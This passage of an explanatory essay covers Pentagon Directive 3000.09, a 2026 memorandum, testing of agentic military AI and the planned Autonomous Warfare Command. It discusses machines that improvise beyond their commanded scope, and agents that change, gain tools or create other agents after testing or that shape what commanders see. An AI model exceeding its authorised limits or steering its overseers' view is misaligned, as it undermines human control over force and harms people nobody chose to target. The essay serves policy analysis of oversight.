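The Pentagon's main rule on such machines, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and its current text from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them.

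The directive also requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar inside a ten-kilometre square within half an hour. If the half hour passes and the radar has gone, the drone may not look for a missile launcher instead, even though destroying one might serve the same purpose.

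A company of soldiers in that position would have a duty to look for another way to achieve the purpose. The directive gives machines nearly the opposite rule, one close to OpenAI's rule for an agent that cannot finish its job within its scope. This seems right for weapons, because a drone that improvises may kill people whom nobody chose to attack, which is worse than a wasted sortie. The rule works best with limits that a machine can measure, such as time and distance. A drone can detect that it has left the square much more easily than it can detect a change in the war aim behind the mission.

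The rule covers only attacks, so it would not have stopped the ambulance vehicle from taking its detour. Nichols notes that the directive also leaves out autonomous cyber operations and systems that are not weapons. Two essayists in Breaking Defense complain that it requires human involvement but gives no doctrine for achieving it.

Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and it seems not to have publicly announced a new version by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest one that outsiders can rely on.

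Several critics give reasons to be wary of a quick, sweeping revision. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them, while people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. EPIC, a privacy group, criticizes the memorandum more broadly in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing it of paying lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties while pushing agencies to adopt AI faster.

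The memorandum allowed 90 days for the weapons rules but 120 days for standard methods of testing AI systems, so the Pentagon was supposed to finish the rules a month before it had a standard way to check that a system obeys them. The testing may also be the harder job. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a system will behave the same way when a test is repeated and that its parts will not change afterward. They conclude that AI agents weaken all eight. An agent that remembers earlier work changes somewhat from week to week, and it may acquire new tools or create other agents after it has passed the test.

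These researchers still see a use for testing. They recommend making narrower claims about what a system can do, such as that it stays within certain limits on a certain kind of mission, and giving the evidence an expiry date. On this view, the military has to keep renewing its approval of an agent for service. An annual review of the directive would help keep the rules current, but an agent that changes weekly needs more frequent checks.

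In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network and promised rigorous testing. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and other military systems and present commanders with options. Such agents can shape what a commander sees before deciding whether to fire a weapon, even though they never fire one themselves. Annett and Giordano describe this danger.

The Pentagon is reorganizing to field many more machines. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on September 30, 2026, for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's 12th combatant command. Each service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

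*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo dated November 30. Under its schedule, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to reach its first working capability by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. If Congress does not grant it, the defense secretary is expected to delegate whatever authority he already has, according to the memo.

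The command's approved mission is mostly about supply. It will work with industry to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers and to gain a cost advantage over the enemy. This leaves open how officers will direct the machines. The memo also gave the services a date, December 4, for instructions on career fields in robotics. Those careers could matter more to mission command than the hardware does if they produce officers who have spent years learning what a particular machine does when its orders no longer fit the situation.

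A Senate committee has voted 18 to nine to approve a bill that could create a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Nichols points out that it would exclude autonomous cyber systems, as Directive 3000.09 does. The cyber agents he would start his trial with therefore fall outside both.
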